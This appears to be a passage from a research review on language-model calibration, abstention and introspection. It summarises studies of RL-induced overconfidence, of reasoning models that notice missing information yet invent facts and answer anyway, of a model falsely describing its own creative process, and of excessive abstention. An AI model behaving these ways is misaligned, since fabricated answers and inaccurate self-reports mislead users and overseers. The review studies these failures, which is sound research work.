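Xie and colleagues keep the reward unchanged and add a round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning uses log loss, so it should pull the model's probabilities back toward the frequencies in the data. They measure confidence from token probabilities, using the probability of the chosen label or, for open questions, a yes-or-no version of P(True).

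Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in this way lowered average ECE across seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88. More reinforcement learning on the same data lowered ECE only to 0.135, a drop Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. For math and trivia, they fine-tuned the model on its own correct responses. Training on the original solutions to grade-school math problems cut accuracy on such problems from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

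The repair makes confidence thresholds usable. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents whenever its confidence on a trivia question was below a chosen threshold. Before fine-tuning, nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%. After fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

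However, the fine-tuning data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, including the questions that asked the model to judge its own answers. The result therefore shows that supervised training can restore calibration on familiar tasks, but not whether it would do so on others. It also concerns token probabilities, so we don't know whether the confidence the model states in words would improve.

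A reward could instead train stated confidence to match an internal signal, such as the model's token probabilities or how often its sampled answers agree. This would need no answer key and would address the mismatch in Damani and colleagues' RLVR model, whose token probabilities ranked its answers much better than its stated confidence did. But the stated confidence could be only as accurate as the signal. That model's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA, so a model trained to report them would still be overconfident. Agreement among samples has a similar limit, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

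### What the reward leaves open

A proper reward determines what a model should report given the information it uses, but not which information it uses. RLCR's reward depends only on the stated confidence and the grade, so two models that give the same answers with the same confidence earn the same reward, even if one bases its confidence only on the question's topic and the other on something in its own processing.

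The reward does favor cues that are more informative. If a model reports its chance of success honestly given some cue, its average reward over many questions is the average of $p^2$, which equals

$$\bar p^{\,2}+\mathrm{Var}(p),$$

where $\bar p$ is its overall accuracy. Model B, the imaginary model that gets half its questions right, would earn 0.25 by stating 0.5 every time. By stating 0.9 for one half of the questions and 0.1 for the other, it earns 0.41. The difference of 0.16 is the resolution in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score.

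But those two halves could be questions about capital cities and questions about obscure birthdays. An outsider with a record of B's past results could then state the same numbers and earn the same 0.41. Damani and colleagues hypothesize that RLCR carries over to unfamiliar tasks partly because the model judges an answer with the same internal representations it used to produce it. They also suggest that reasoning about uncertainty and training on a model that keeps improving could contribute. The reward would be the same whichever explanation is true.

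## Do reasoning models know when they are right, and do they hold back when they are not?

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Researchers can measure its confidence before, during or after this reasoning, and a signal that works well at one point can fail at another.

### Why the probability of the final answer misleads

Suppose a model works through a math problem ten times and arrives at 12 in six attempts and 15 in the other four. By the time it writes the answer, the text above already contains the conclusion, so the model gives that answer a probability near 1 in every attempt. Its uncertainty lies in which chain of thought it happened to write. If $x$ is the question, $a$ an answer and $z$ a possible chain of thought, then

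$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,z).$$

After a model has reasoned through a question $x$, the probability it assigns to its answer $a$ is $P(a\mid x,z)$, which is close to 1 for whatever answer the reasoning $z$ reaches. The probability of the answer given only the question, $P(a\mid x)$, is more useful. It is about 0.6 for the answer 12, but estimating it takes many complete attempts at the question.

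*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) measured answer probabilities for two reasoning models, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 235B. Correctness typically accounted for less than 1% of the variation in these probabilities.

### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

The best moment to measure a model's confidence depends on how the model learned to reason. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same math problems. The first copy learned by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a larger reasoning model, the second by RLVR, and the third by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token.

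They scored confidence by how sharply the model favored one next token over the alternatives:

$$c=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\in \text{top }k}\log p(v).$$

The sum is over the $k$ most likely tokens. With $k=2$, an even split gives a score of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. Because the score is not a probability, it can show discrimination but not calibration in the usual sense, although the paper uses the word "calibration".

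Before the model began reasoning, they tested whether the score tended to be higher for problems it would solve than for those it would not. While it reasoned, they stopped attempts whose score fell below a threshold, cutting token use to 30% of the usual amount. Afterwards, they took a majority vote over the answers from either all the attempts or only the most confident tenth.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | AIME 2024 accuracy, all tokens → 30% of tokens | Accuracy by vote, all attempts → most confident tenth |
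|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.594 | not reported | 46.2% → 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 18.8% → 26.9% | 59.8% → 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 21.6% → 22.9% | 57.4% → 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 20.8% → 26.5% | 58.5% → 53.5% |

The first and last columns average four math tests. On these figures, the model trained with reinforcement learning had the worst confidence signal before reasoning and the best afterwards. Its right and wrong attempts showed similar confidence early on and diverged once the model had committed to an approach. In the distilled model, wrong attempts gradually became more confident than right ones, so selecting the confident attempts lowered accuracy.

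However, an AUROC of 0.320 is well below chance, so the signal was reversed, not absent. Treating high scores as a sign of difficulty would give an AUROC of 0.680, better than the distilled model's 0.644. The score also describes only the first token of the reasoning, so it may show how fixed the model's opening words are, which need not involve any estimate of its chances of being right.

The benefit after reasoning is less certain than the average gain of 5.4 points makes it look. Most of that gain came from two AIME competitions with 30 problems each, where accuracy rose by 6.7 and 11.4 points. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems, and did not change on the fourth test. Li and colleagues raised the average gain to 6.1 points by using only the last 40% of each attempt, but they chose that interval using results from one of the four tests. All these results come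 from one small model family and one subject.

### Do chains of thought help or hurt calibration?

Nakkiran and colleagues found that a chain of thought can make models poorly calibrated, while *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that it helps models state their confidence. The two studies used different measures and different models. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers and found base models underconfident in math. Yoon and colleagues measured the confidence that finished reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters stated in words.

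The same reasoning model may give answers that vary more from one attempt to the next than its accuracy would justify, yet still judge its finished reasoning well within each attempt.

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Each model answered a question and then chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning model had a better ECE, a better Brier score and a better AUROC. Results for three of the pairs on two sets of factual questions were:

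| Models, ordinary → reasoning | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.30 → 0.20 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.08 → 0.03 | 0.68 → 0.78 | 0.25 → 0.21 |
| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.13 → 0.10 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.30 → 0.29 |

Accuracy barely rose and in one case fell, so greater capability does not explain the lower calibration error. The count of 33 may be slightly inflated, though. Two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical figures in all 16 cells of the main results, which suggests that someone entered one model's results twice.

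To find out what helped, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's chains of thought and asked it for its confidence again. When they removed the passages in which the model tried alternatives or backtracked, ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.04 to 0.16. Removing the passage in which it explicitly assessed its confidence raised ECE only to 0.06. They also showed ordinary models three examples of this exploratory reasoning, which lowered GLM-4's ECE from 0.15 to 0.03 and raised its AUROC from 0.63 to 0.80 without any training.

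Considering alternatives therefore seems to matter more than thinking about confidence. A model that has written down two plausible answers can use them as evidence of its uncertainty when it chooses a confidence level. Simply making the models reason for longer, by adding the word "Wait", brought no reliable improvement.

These results are consistent with the overconfidence that reinforcement learning causes. The ordinary models were easy to beat, since Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence levels. R1-Distill-Qwen, the model in the editing experiment, learned to reason by imitating another model's output rather than through reinforcement learning of its own. It also rarely stated a confidence below 55%, even on NonambigQA, where it got only 49% of the questions right.

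### Questions that have no good answer

Better confidence estimates are of limited use if the model answers regardless of them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) was the first broad test of abstention in reasoning models. It includes 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others leave out essential information, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram.

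A reply counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem or asked for clarification. A small language model graded the replies and agreed with human graders on 88% of a sample. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

Larger models were hardly better. Llama 3.1 abstained about as often with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion. To isolate the effect of training for reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they came from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less on math and science questions, including grade-school problems with everything but the final question removed. The models often invented the missing facts and gave a definite answer.

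Developers had trained both of these models on written examples of reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training, provides better evidence. Abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then declined after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If training rewards only right answers, a model earns no reward for pointing out that a question has no answer.

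When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, it answered answerable questions more accurately, but it abstained on unanswerable ones about as often as before on one dataset and less often on another. The chains of thought expressed more uncertainty than the final answers. A prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little increase in unnecessary abstention.

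The benchmark mostly tests whether a model recognizes a defect in the question. Anyone who reads the question about the dog can see that the dog's weight is missing, which requires no knowledge of one's own limits. A model could pass such a test and still make up an obscure person's birthday. The models in the study also date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current systems.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

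Later work found that when reasoning models fail to say that a problem has no solution, they have often recognized internally that it has none. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reported this in large reasoning models, and *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) measured how often it happens in three small Qwen3 reasoning models.

One of their problems is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, given the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the initial rate. The model typically notes within a few sentences that the initial rate is missing, then assumes one and calculates an exact price.

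Qwen3-4B abstained on 47% of 404 unanswerable questions in math, history and science. A second model, given only the question and the chain of thought, judged that the reasoning had identified the problem with the question in nearly four cases out of five. Qwen3-4B still answered in 42.7% of those cases, which made up about a third of all the questions and more than 60% of the failures to abstain. In most of the other failures, Qwen3-4B had not clearly identified the problem.

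Li and Gu then added two sentences to the prompt, telling the model to answer if the information given was sufficient and abstain if not. The reminder contains no hint about any particular question, yet abstention rose from 47.0% to 74.8%. Accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed, from 90.6% to 90.3%. The model also used about a third as many tokens on the unanswerable questions, because it no longer tried repeatedly to find a way to answer them.

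Training on the payphone problem alone was enough to make the change permanent. The model wrote 32 attempts at the problem without the reminder. A frozen copy of the model, with the reminder, then computed probabilities for each next token in those attempts, and training moved the first model's probabilities toward the copy's. This needed no answer key and no label marking the problem as unanswerable.

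| Qwen3-4B | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| With the reminder | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| After ten training updates | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

After the ten updates, the model overrode its own diagnosis in 4.5% of cases, down from 42.7%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3.5 points, partly because the model now declined some of them. Further training increased false abstention on hard science questions, where the model's lack of knowledge can look like missing information.

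The payphone problem worked as a training example because it was missing a fact. When Li and Gu restored that fact, the initial rate, and repeated the training, abstention stayed at 45.8%. Several other unanswerable problems worked nearly as well, but problems on which the reminder had barely changed the model's probabilities brought almost no benefit.

Probes suggest that training changed the model's behavior but not its ability to detect unanswerable questions. A probe on the original model's activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.957. The same probe scored 0.955 on the trained model.

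Much of the failure in these small models, then, was a habit of finishing the task. That is encouraging for developers, since a habit should be easier to change than an inability. But the method requires that the model can already spot the problem when reminded, so it offers little help with a confident factual error that neither the model nor its prompted copy detects.

### Does confidence drive the choice to abstain?

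For abstention to protect users from such factual errors, it has to depend on how likely the answer is to be wrong. The experiments by Kumaran and colleagues showed that confidence affects the choice, with a tipping point of about 77% for GPT-4o. In another part of that study, they told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold. If $C$ is the confidence they had measured beforehand, in percent, the threshold at which the model was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

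$$T_{50}=1.80\,C-97.6.$$

If a model followed the instruction exactly, $T_{50}$, the threshold at which it abstains half the time, would equal its confidence $C$. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, its $T_{50}$ was 46%, so it abstained half the time even though it was told to answer if its confidence was above 46%. At 100% confidence, the formula gives a $T_{50}$ of only 82%.

GPT-4o was thus too cautious, unlike the models that Kalai and colleagues tested with stated penalties, which were too bold. The wording may explain part of the difference, because abstaining in this experiment meant asking an "oracle" model for advice, which is more attractive than giving no answer. The researchers had also rescaled GPT-4o's probabilities to match its accuracy on other questions, so $C$ was their corrected estimate rather than a number the model had stated. DeepSeek's slope of 1.05 was closer to the ideal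 of 1, while Gemma 3's slope of 0.66 meant that its confidence had too little effect on its decisions.

Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. This was surprising because stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran's later paper investigates what stated confidence reflects, if not correctness.

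In that experiment, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that it would later have a chance to abstain. It then saw its answer again and either committed to showing it to a user or replaced it with "I don't know". Kumaran calculated how well the rating predicted each outcome:

$$\Delta=\text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

A positive value means that the rating predicted the model's own later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

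The experiment included four reasoning models, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Thinking, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 235B, each tested on four benchmarks. The difference was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16, compared with a median of 0.13 for four models without reasoning. The reasoning models held back selectively. They abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones in all 16 combinations, but the gap was only 5 to 26 percentage points.

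The difference can be positive even when stated confidence is an estimate of correctness. The imaginary Model B is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.90 for correctness. If it commits to its high-confidence answers and abstains on the rest, its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, so $\Delta$ is 0.10. Any model that abstains below a confidence cutoff will show a similar gap, because its confidence fully determines whether it abstains but is an imperfect predictor of whether it is correct.

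Kumaran addresses this problem by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for and testing what the remainder predicted. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should predict nothing. In the models without reasoning, it still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). This is good evidence that their stated confidence includes a readiness to stand by an answer, separate from the likelihood that the answer is right.

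The evidence is weaker for reasoning models. Stated confidence kept most of its power to predict abstention after the effect of token probabilities was removed, but those probabilities contained almost no information in the first place. The models also saw the same answer and chain of thought when they rated their confidence and when they chose whether to commit. A persuasive chain of thought could raise both their confidence and their willingness to commit, even if it was unsound.

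Kumaran also examined the activations of Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning switched off, just after it had answered and before it saw the option to abstain. One probe predicted whether the model would abstain (AUROC 0.94) much better than another predicted whether its answer was correct (0.66). Pushing the activations toward low stated confidence, along a direction unrelated to token probabilities, made the model abstain more often. So something in these activations helps determine whether the model will abstain, but it is only loosely related to whether the answer is right.

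### Letting a teammate answer

A model's choices can show its confidence even when it doesn't state a number. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted a method from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In his Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate first answer 50 questions, and the model learns which of the teammate's answers were right. The model then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible between them. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should pass every question that it has less than a 60% chance of getting right.

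Ackerman compared these choices with the model's answers to the same questions outside the game. Many of the models tended to delegate the questions they had got wrong, even after he accounted for visible signs of difficulty. The correlations were weak to moderate, at most 0.3 to 0.5, and varied widely between sets of questions. Newer models generally did better. All of them also relied heavily on the visible signs of difficulty, which any observer could use, and Ackerman could not rule out that his controls had missed others.

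An interim report on the project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, shows why team scores can hide this ability. Eight of 11 models scored higher by delegating on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, but only two did on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. The scores depended partly on how willing the models were to delegate. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too many questions, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too few. Some models also changed right answers to wrong ones during the game.

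When the report instead measured how well each choice to answer or delegate matched the model's earlier success, most models did better than chance on all four sets of questions, and the highest correlation was 0.32. A model can therefore have useful information about whether it will succeed and still gain nothing from it, because it uses the wrong threshold for deciding when to delegate.

### Forecasting success on longer tasks

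An agent that spends hours on a programming task needs to forecast whether it will succeed while there is still time to stop. Small errors in its confidence about each step can produce a large error about the whole task. If a task has 20 independent steps and the agent completes each with probability 0.95, it finishes the task 36% of the time. If it estimated that probability at 0.97, it would expect to finish 54% of the time.

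*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) works out when to stop a chain of thought, which raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Let $V_t$ be the probability that the final answer will be right, given everything the model has written up to token $t$. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and stopping is worth $r$, which reflects the value of handing the problem to a person or a stronger model. The rule is to stop as soon as $V_t$ falls below $r$.

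If the model stops on a share $\alpha$ of problems and gets a share $S$ of the others right, its average reward is

$$J=\alpha r+(1-\alpha)S.$$

Suppose a model solves 40% of problems. Partway through, half of its attempts have a 70% chance of success and the other half have a 10% chance. With $r=0.3$, finishing every attempt earns 0.40 on average, while stopping the unpromising half earns 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50.

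Davidov and colleagues prove that this rule never does worse than finishing every attempt if $V_t$ is exact. It also does at least as well as deciding at one fixed point, unless attempts that look hopeless often recover before that point. In practice, they estimated $V_t$ with a small probe trained at every token to predict whether the final answer would be right.

Phi-3 normally solved 16% of OlympiadBench, a set of hard math problems. When the rule stopped 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods tested. For Qwen2.5, which normally solved 43%, the figures were 91% and 75%.

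The answers become much more reliable, but the model solves far fewer problems. Out of 100 problems, Phi-3 would answer ten and get about six right, whereas it would have solved 16 if left to finish. The forecast also comes from a probe that the researchers trained, so it does not show that the model would stop on its own.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task, and on tasks with many steps they asked again as the work went on. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though Claude models were an exception.

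Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a task, even though seeing more of what the task involves should make the forecast easier. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on these tasks, although they did better in Yoon and colleagues' tests with single questions.

Barkan and colleagues also let models choose whether to take on tasks when failure was costly. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted tasks they should have turned down. After seeing their own failures, some models lowered their estimates and chose better, while others remained overconfident.

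## What would separate self-knowledge from a surface skill?

An agent that gives itself a 60% chance of finishing a task may have no information about its own workings. A weather forecaster can be perfectly calibrated about rain because she has learned which conditions come before it. A language model could similarly have learned which kinds of questions and tasks tend to go wrong.

A model's confidence in an answer may not be about the model, since P(True), the probability it assigns to the answer being true, is a judgment about the world. "Do I know who the first president was?" is about the model, but a model can also answer it by judging how hard the question about the president looks.

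Some models may use a related shortcut. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an earlier case study of how a model distinguishes people and things it knows about from those it doesn't. The mechanism that made this judgment appeared to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieved the facts. Such a model could recognize a famous name and predict that it can give the person's birthday without checking whether it can recall the date.

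### Three accounts of self-knowledge

Philosophers disagree about how people know their own minds, and their accounts would require different things of a model.

On the inner-sense account, people perceive their own mental states somewhat as they perceive a tree. Armstrong (1968), in *Introspection*, a chapter of *A Materialist Theory of the Mind*, describes "a self-scanning process in the brain". He holds that no mental state can be aware of itself, so the scanning state must be different from the state it scans. When the scan is accurate, the scanned state causes the person's awareness of it. The scan can also go wrong, as when someone mistakes their fear for anger. Armstrong thinks purposeful thought depends on this process, since a person doing a calculation in their head has to be aware of the stage they have reached.

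A model with an inner sense would need one internal state that represents another. For example, one state might register whether the model's attempt to recall a birthday had succeeded, and the outcome of that attempt would have to cause that state. A poorly calibrated model could still have an inner sense, because an inner sense can be inaccurate. Armstrong also argues that it is only an empirical fact that we can't directly perceive other people's mental states. Researchers can already read some of a model's internal states with probes, so outsiders may be at a disadvantage only because they lack the resources and tools.

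*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) summarizes Peter Carruthers's view that people learn about their own minds through the same kind of inference that they use on other people. A model could do this by reading what it has written. If its chain of thought has switched between two answers four times, the model could reasonably infer that its confidence is low, but so could anyone else who read the chain of thought.

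On the transparency account, a version of which Alex Byrne has defended, people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. Neta's *The Puzzle of Transparency* quotes Gareth Evans, who said that someone asked "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" would consider the same facts as if asked whether there will be one. P(True) fits this pattern. A model would need only a view about the world and a rule for turning "this is so" into "I believe this". But the rule applies equally to false beliefs, so a model that accepts a popular misconception could correctly report that it believes it and still be wrong about whether it knows the answer.

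The choice of account therefore affects what counts as evidence of self-knowledge. If Carruthers is right about people, a model that judges itself from its own transcript is doing what we do, even without private information, but on Armstrong's account that model has not introspected.

### How people misjudge themselves

Human self-reports are not a reliable standard either. Singh and colleagues cite a 1977 paper in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often make up plausible explanations for their own behavior and believe them. Language models learn from text that contains many such explanations, so a model's fluent account of how it reached an answer is weak evidence of how it did so.

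In work published in 1997, Asher Koriat found that people's judgments of how well they have memorized something can depend on cues such as familiarity, without access to the memory itself. A student may feel sure of a chapter because the pages look familiar, then fail to recall what they say. Familiarity usually goes with knowledge, so confidence based on it can be well calibrated on ordinary questions but unreliable where familiarity and knowledge don't match.

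Familiarity also shows why "surface skill" can mean more than one thing. Anyone can see how hard a question looks, but not how familiar it feels to a particular student. A student who relies on that feeling can therefore use information that outsiders lack without inspecting the knowledge in question.

### Is the right cause enough?

AI researchers disagree about how much access to itself a model needs before its reports count as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes one of the model's internal states or mechanisms and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

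In one of their examples, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which included reading the poem aloud several times. The description fails as self-knowledge because the model had no way to read aloud. The best explanation is that it was imitating the way human writers describe their work.

Comșa and Shanahan's successful example concerns temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. They asked an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the model reasoned from the style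 back to the temperature. Comșa and Shanahan count this as minimal introspection. They chose the examples to illustrate the definition and did not measure how often the model was right.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person can now accurately report that they have a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else in the room could have learned of the fever the same way, by reading the thermometer.

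Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, which means that the model has information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and records lacks. Under their full definition, a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process that needs no more computation and that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use.

The two definitions differ on a common way of measuring confidence. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could sample several answers to a question, measure how similar they are and report its uncertainty. This would satisfy their definition but not Song and colleagues', because an outsider could collect the same samples with the same amount of computation. But if a model could tell in a single pass how much its answers would vary, and an outsider needed ten samples or a computationally intensive probe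 to find out, that would satisfy both definitions.

### The temperature experiment

Song and colleagues tested the temperature example on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or a sentence in no specified style about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). They ran each combination three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Each model then judged its own temperature.

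The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. Three of the four also answered "high" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The models were judging how creative the sentence was, which depended more on the instructions than on the temperature.

In a second study, all four models judged the temperature used to write each of the sentences generated at 0.5 or below or at 1.5 or above. Models were no more accurate about their own sentences than other models were, and none of these judgments was better than chance.

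This is good evidence that the models had no reliable knowledge of their temperature, but it is weak evidence about privileged access in general. The software applies the temperature when it draws a token, after the model has computed its output probabilities, so the setting leaves a trace only in the text, where anyone can look for it. Any advantage a model has in judging itself would also be hard to detect when every judge performs at chance. The experiment mainly shows why an accurate report with the right cause is not enough to establish self-knowledge, because a few well-chosen examples had made the ability to report temperature look real.

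### Using a state and representing it

Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access is not enough without second-order computation, which is processing that represents the model's own internal states rather than merely using them.

All of a language model's processing uses its internal states. When it classifies a film review as positive or negative, it computes the answer from its activations, but we wouldn't call that introspection. Singh and colleagues compare using internal states and introspecting on them to two kinds of program. An ordinary program uses values in memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

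A simple rule could output "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large. If tampering always makes them larger, the rule will report it accurately, and an outsider who sees only the text could not match it. But the rule works like a smoke alarm, in that a trigger simply produces a fixed output. A model that predicts its own answer by silently working it out would also have privileged access without second-order computation, since it uses its ordinary processing and then reports the result.

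Their definition is demanding, and they acknowledge that it targets the inner-sense view. Carruthers's account is easier to satisfy. They offer no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another.

Privileged access is easier to test, and two earlier studies that seemed to find it did not hold up. In one, Li Ji-An and colleagues labeled sentences about everyday actions according to the activations the sentences produced in a model. After seeing some labeled examples, the model labeled new sentences better than chance. But the labels, though based on activations, also followed the meaning of the sentences, such as whether someone had done something wrong. When Singh and colleagues derived labels from an arbitrary direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always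 choosing the more common label.

The other study, by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, asked models how strongly they favored a fact they had learned over a contradictory claim in the prompt. Gemma 3 27B chose the correct level out of three for the learned fact 48% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the two competing answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", and it was right 55% of the time. They suspect it relied on properties such as how common the names are. An outsider can thus sometimes predict from the question what an experimenter measures deep inside a model.

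### Noticing an injected concept

A researcher can rule out clues in the text by changing a model's internal state and leaving the text alone. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, did this with a method he calls concept injection. He recorded the model's activations when he asked it about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average for other words to get the activation pattern for that word. He added this pattern to the model's activations during a different conversation. In that conversation, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

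A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, so that it could not have worked out the answer from its own words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never reported one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

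Lindsey requires that a report be accurate, that it depend on the state it describes, and that this dependence not pass through the model's earlier output. He also requires the model to represent internally that the state is present, which is close to Singh and colleagues' second-order condition. He acknowledges that his evidence for this internal representation is only indirect.

The experiment guarantees that the text holds no clue, but it is less clear what the model detects. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were either both true or both false. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding trials with no injection, in which a misleading prompt repeatedly told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it said had to relate to that concept.

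Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, with very few false reports on ordinary trials. But when they could answer only "injection" or "no injection", they also often labeled the misleading prompts as injections. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, that the text had manipulated the model. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly said nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result but also failed with three options.

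In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models often detect an injected concept without identifying it. The researchers injected 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent replies and Llama in 32%, but neither named the right concept in more than 14% at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple".

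When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, the model detected the injection about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often at the middle and later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones. This suggests that the model first detects something odd and then guesses what it is, and that continued injection pushes the guess toward the right word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may notice a real disturbance and then invent an explanation.

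Part of the detection rate came from a tendency to answer yes. At many layers, the injected models were about as likely to report an injection in another model as in themselves. At one of the better layers, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it answered yes to either of these questions, so this tendency does not explain the whole effect.

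### What the defenders can reply

A misleading prompt also changes a model's internal state. If a model is monitoring that state, it might correctly detect something abnormal and be wrong only about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor could fail to identify where a disturbance came from. Their result is therefore strong evidence that these models don't recognize injections as such, but weaker evidence against cruder self-monitoring. They also could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

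Another reply draws on Lindsey's other experiments. In one, he injected a concept while the model processed an unrelated sentence. When asked what it was thinking about, the model could name a word related to the concept. It could also still copy the sentence exactly, so it had not confused the injected concept with the sentence. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this best, although every model he tested did better than chance.

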